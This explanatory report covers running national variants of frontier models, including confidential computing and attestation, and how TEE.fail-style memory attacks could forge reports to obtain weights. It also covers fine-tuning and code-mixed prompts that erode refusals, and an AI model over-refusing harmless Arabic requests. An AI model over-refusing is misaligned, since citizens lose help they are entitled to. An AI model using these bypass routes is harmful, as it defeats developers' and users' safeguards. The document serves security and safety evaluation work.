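If the ministry needs a model trained on its own data, training an adapter on a shared base model avoids creating another full copy. When the developer also runs the training, the ministry's staff never handle checkpoints or see the training signals that could help someone attack other customers' assistants. The ministry can still upload examples that weaken the safeguards, so the developer has to test the tuned model.

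The tuning data have to go wherever the developer trains. In June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), customers could tune Gemini 3.5 Flash at one location in the US and one in Europe. Later that year, Google Cloud let customers tune Gemini 3.8 Flash in its US and EU regions. An Estonian ministry could therefore keep its examples in the EU, but a Chilean or Emirati ministry would have to send them to the US or Europe.

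The ministry also has to trust that the developer trained the model as agreed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTune, a system that could provide some evidence that it did. AFTune records hashes, which are short fingerprints of the model's numbers, at checkpoints during training, and saves intermediate values to check later. Adapters reduce the storage this needs because the system stores the frozen base weights only once. But verification doesn't hide the ministry's records from the developer.

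### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk. A server has to decrypt the weights to use them, though, and an administrator could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent that. A sealed national variant would start up roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the country. Anyone who copies the file has nothing usable without the key.
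2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a separate environment whose memory the processor encrypts. The administrators' software never gets the memory keys.
3. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software in that environment and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU supplies a report of its own. This is called remote attestation.
4. The developer's key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved.
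5. If they match, the service releases the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

On recent NVIDIA GPUs, the protection also covers GPU memory and the links between chips, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. It covers prompts and answers as well as weights.

Attestation shows which program is running, but that program could still be malicious. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers closed models on a customer's own cluster, lists threats the design doesn't stop. The model provider could supply malicious software, the application could log users' questions, or someone could compromise the administrator who controls key release. The list also includes physical attacks and side channels, which reveal information through indirect clues such as timing. The operator can still shut the model down,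 even though it can't read the weights.

A government with sensitive records therefore needs somebody it trusts to inspect the developer's software before approving its fingerprint. The developer may not want to show the code, and each update would need another inspection.

### Tuning with both secrets hidden

The same steps can protect the state's data during training. The developer encrypts the base model and the state encrypts its records, each with its own key. Each checks the attestation report and releases its key only if it accepts the training software. The machine then trains the variant and encrypts the result before saving it.

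Google Cloud sells a service, Confidential Space, for joint training of this kind. It is designed to hide data from all parties, including the operator of the environment. No government has publicly said that it tuned a closed frontier model this way.

The closest published test is in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), which describes a system that hides a private adapter from the cloud operator and users' questions from the adapter's owner. The base model was public, but in a national variant it would be the developer's main secret. The experiment also ran a finished adapter and did not train one. The cloud platform reported an out-of-date security version, so the experimenters had to set their checks to accept it. A government with stricter checks would have had to wait for the operator to update the platform.

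Hiding the records during training doesn't stop the finished model from memorizing them. The partners also have to agree on who holds the key to that model. They could require both partners' keys each time it starts, which would prevent either from running it alone but would also let either switch it off.

### Google's Gemini in a customer's building

Google already sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a sealed system that runs on customers' own premises. In August 2025, SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reported that the air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks, was generally available and that a connected version was in preview. Early users included HTX, the Singapore agency that has also joined Mistral's Forge.

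In the connected form, the customer buys and maintains the hardware, while Google installs and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. Google's public documents describe the hardware as one server of an exact specification, with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The customer gives Google the server's identification numbers, and a Google technician visits to set up the software.

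Gemini then runs in confidential virtual machines, whose state Google must be able to keep checking over the internet. According to Google Cloud, the virtual machines shut down if the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, and stay off until it returns. A thief who unplugged and took the server would be left with encrypted files.

A ministry would also lose its assistant if an undersea cable broke or Google ended the service. Its questions and answers can stay in the building, but the model can't run without Google's continuing cooperation. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) describe a smaller restriction of this kind in the preview, where customers had to contact Google to disable a cloud project or service on their own system.

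The air-gapped form can't depend on a constant connection, so it should be better protected against a cutoff. For the same reason, Google couldn't remotely shut down a server that the host had seized.

It isn't clear that either form can run a national variant. NVIDIA says confidential computing protects the data customers use to fine-tune Gemini on their premises, which suggests that tuning is at least planned. But Google's documents for the connected form list only one supported model, the general Gemini 2.5 Flash.

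### Physical attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers disclosed several attacks that defeat confidential computing by placing a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, work because current processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An attacker who can watch or redirect the memory traffic can use this to extract secrets.

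Those secrets can include the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker who stole a signing key could forge a report for a machine that had no working protection, and the developer's key service might then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail researchers could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection in this way.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors, including its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server chips with DDR5 memory, the current type. The server Google requires uses DDR5 and the Xeon Platinum 8592+, a fifth-generation chip. That doesn't show that anyone has extracted Gemini's weights. According to the account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also take over the core of the operating system, and Google may have defenses it doesn't describe publicly.

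Intel treats such physical attacks as outside the technology's scope. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand exactly these attacks. Intel's position is reasonable for a company that rents a server in a guarded cloud building, where the main worry is other software or a curious administrator. Schneier's objection is more relevant to a national data center, because the party the developer may distrust owns the building and can open the server.

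A fix would require new memory encryption hardware, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for that. He proposes instead that an organization issue a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. The developer's key service could then check that a request came from an approved site, which would add about 5 milliseconds. This would prevent a criminal from passing off a server elsewhere as part of the national data center.

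The certificate wouldn't help if the national data center's operator were the attacker. Sakurai excludes that case and makes each organization responsible for its own physical security. A developer that wants more protection needs people or sensors it trusts at the data center, and the country would have to accept foreign inspections of a government building.

### A smaller or older base model

A developer can reduce what attackers would gain from a physical attack by sending foreign sites a weaker model. OpenAI already reserves the right to withhold advanced models from some environments. Google seems to do something similar. In June 2026, it offered Gemini 2.5 Flash on customers' premises, while its cloud customers could tune the newer 3.5 Flash. The difference could also come from the work of certifying each model for sealed hardware.

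The labor ministry might lose little by using a weaker model, because a retrieval system supplies the text of the law and a modest model can write a polite answer about holiday pay. A defense or health agency may lose much more. A weaker model can still leak state records, and if the developer distilled a small model from a stronger one, it may keep some of the stronger model's abilities.

Small models may also need more safety testing. In the experiments described next, models with about 1 billion weights changed more after tuning than models with 3 to 4 billion.

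### Safety tests in the language people use

A test in English may miss the damage that harmless tuning data can do to a model's safeguards. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They wrote 1,000 harmless prompts and answers in English with the help of a language model, translated them into eight other languages and used them to train adapters for six small open models. They then tested the tuned models with 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the tuning data.

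The table gives the results for Gemma-3-1B, the model whose safeguards suffered most.

| Language of the tuning data | Harmful English requests answered, before and after | Harmful requests in the tuning language answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same as English |
| Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |

These figures come from fairly aggressive training. With a gentler setting, the Portuguese version answered 42.5% of the harmful Portuguese requests, still more than twice as many as before.

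The larger Gemma-3-4B is a more worrying example for national variants. After tuning in other languages, it generally answered fewer harmful requests in English. But the version tuned in Portuguese answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model did. A developer that tested only in English could have concluded that tuning had made the model safer. General ability scores didn't reliably reveal the problem either.

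Other models became more cautious, though one of them may have been breaking down, since it also answered fewer harmless requests. The models in the main study had at most 4 billion weights, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such figures. The researchers tuned four open models on English tasks and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety usually got worse during the first two passes through the training data and then recovered. By the end, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before tuning. Hawkins and colleagues' main results come from models trained for one pass, when the damage may be near its peak.

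Some of the apparent harm was also a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous request with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't test other languages, so their finding doesn't contradict the Portuguese result, but it shows why people need to read a sample of the answers.

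Government AI institutes jointly tested two open models in ten languages, using about 700 prompts per language and native speakers to check the automatic scores (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The share of acceptable answers in other languages stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. In Malay, Cantonese and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Neither model had been tuned for a particular country, so the results provide a baseline for national variants rather than evidence about them.

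A ministry also needs to know whether its assistant refuses too many harmless requests. For example, it might mistake a worker's question about how to fight a dismissal for a request about violence. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo refused 44.8% of harmless Arabic requests in a test designed to provoke such mistakes, compared with 10.3% in English. For another model, Llama, extra safety training in many languages reduced wrongful refusals in Arabic from 7.1% to 1.2%.

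The tests should also include prompts that mix languages in one sentence, as people in many countries do. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites an experiment in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 40% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

Developers can try to preserve the safeguards during tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which good behavior taught during a model's initial training survived later harmless training. But Li and colleagues found that defenses built for one stage of tuning rarely stopped attacks at another. The safest practice is to test the exact version that people will use, after any merging or compression.

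For every release, the country has to spend time finding native speakers to test the variant, and it may have to give up some privacy by showing the developer how the variant answers politically sensitive questions. The developer needs the right to block a variant that fails.

### A register with expiry dates

Every copy should have an entry in a shared register that lists its base version, location, key holder, responsible person and expiry date. Adapters and backups need entries too. An engineer who finds a security flaw could use the register to see which sites to call, and forgotten test copies would be easier to notice.

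In a sealed system, the key service can enforce the expiry date by not releasing keys after it. A server that is already running would also need a regular check like Google's, because otherwise it could keep running until someone restarted it. If the weights are ordinary files on the state's machines, the expiry date depends entirely on the state keeping its promise to delete them.

A server's certification also needs to end at some point. Under Sakurai's scheme, an organization revokes the certificate when it sells or retires the machine, without waiting for the manufacturer.

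The country would have to tell a foreign company where its government servers are, and could no longer keep an old model indefinitely. To be able to prove later what its assistant told a citizen, the ministry can save the answers instead of the model.

### Two packages for the labor ministry

Suppose the developer offers the ministry a choice of two packages. In the first, the developer trains an adapter and runs it on its own servers. In the second, the partners train a variant inside confidential hardware, merge it and run it in a sealed national data center.

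| | Adapter on the developer's servers | Merged variant in a sealed national center |
|---|---|---|
| New full copies | None | At least one, plus backups |
| Tuning data | The developer receives them | Can stay in the country, hidden from the developer |
| Citizens' questions | Usually leave the country | Can stay in the country |
| A host that opens the server | Not a risk in the country | Could obtain the complete model |
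| Power to stop the service | Developer | Developer, through the keys, and the state |
| Safety fixes | Developer installs them once | Developer and state must coordinate |

For a public assistant that explains published law, the first package is clearly better. The dialect examples aren't secret, and the ministry would gain little from guarding another copy of a frontier model. The ministry could still ask citizens not to enter case details.

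The choice is harder if the ministry wants to train on inspection reports or whistleblower complaints. National law may forbid sending them abroad, and a contract with the developer can't override a foreign court's order to hand them over. Companies have similar concerns. In Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud*, an executive of the Japanese telecom company KDDI mentions data locality and regulation among the needs that running Gemini locally would meet.

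A government might also reasonably worry more about losing the service than about losing the weights. Theft of the base model would mainly hurt the developer and anyone the thief attacked with it, whereas a cutoff would hurt the ministry immediately, as happened to Anthropic's customers during the 18-day US restriction in June 2026. The government could therefore decide that the second package is worth its extra risk, even though much of that risk falls on other people.

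But a sealed center protects against a cutoff only if the developer's keys last long enough. With Google's 30-minute limit, the ministry's assistant could stop almost as quickly as one hosted abroad. If the keys had lasted 30 days without contact with the developer, the assistant could have kept running through the whole June restriction. A host that seized the server would also have a working copy for 30 days, so the developer would probably offer those terms only for an older model or to a government it trusted.

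The ministry could leave the public assistant on the developer's servers and put a second assistant for inspectors in the national center. The inspectors' assistant could run on the general model with retrieval, which would keep the reports out of the weights, or with an unmerged adapter if retrieval wasn't enough. Either way, the country would still have a full copy to guard, but the ministry could delete its records without destroying the model.
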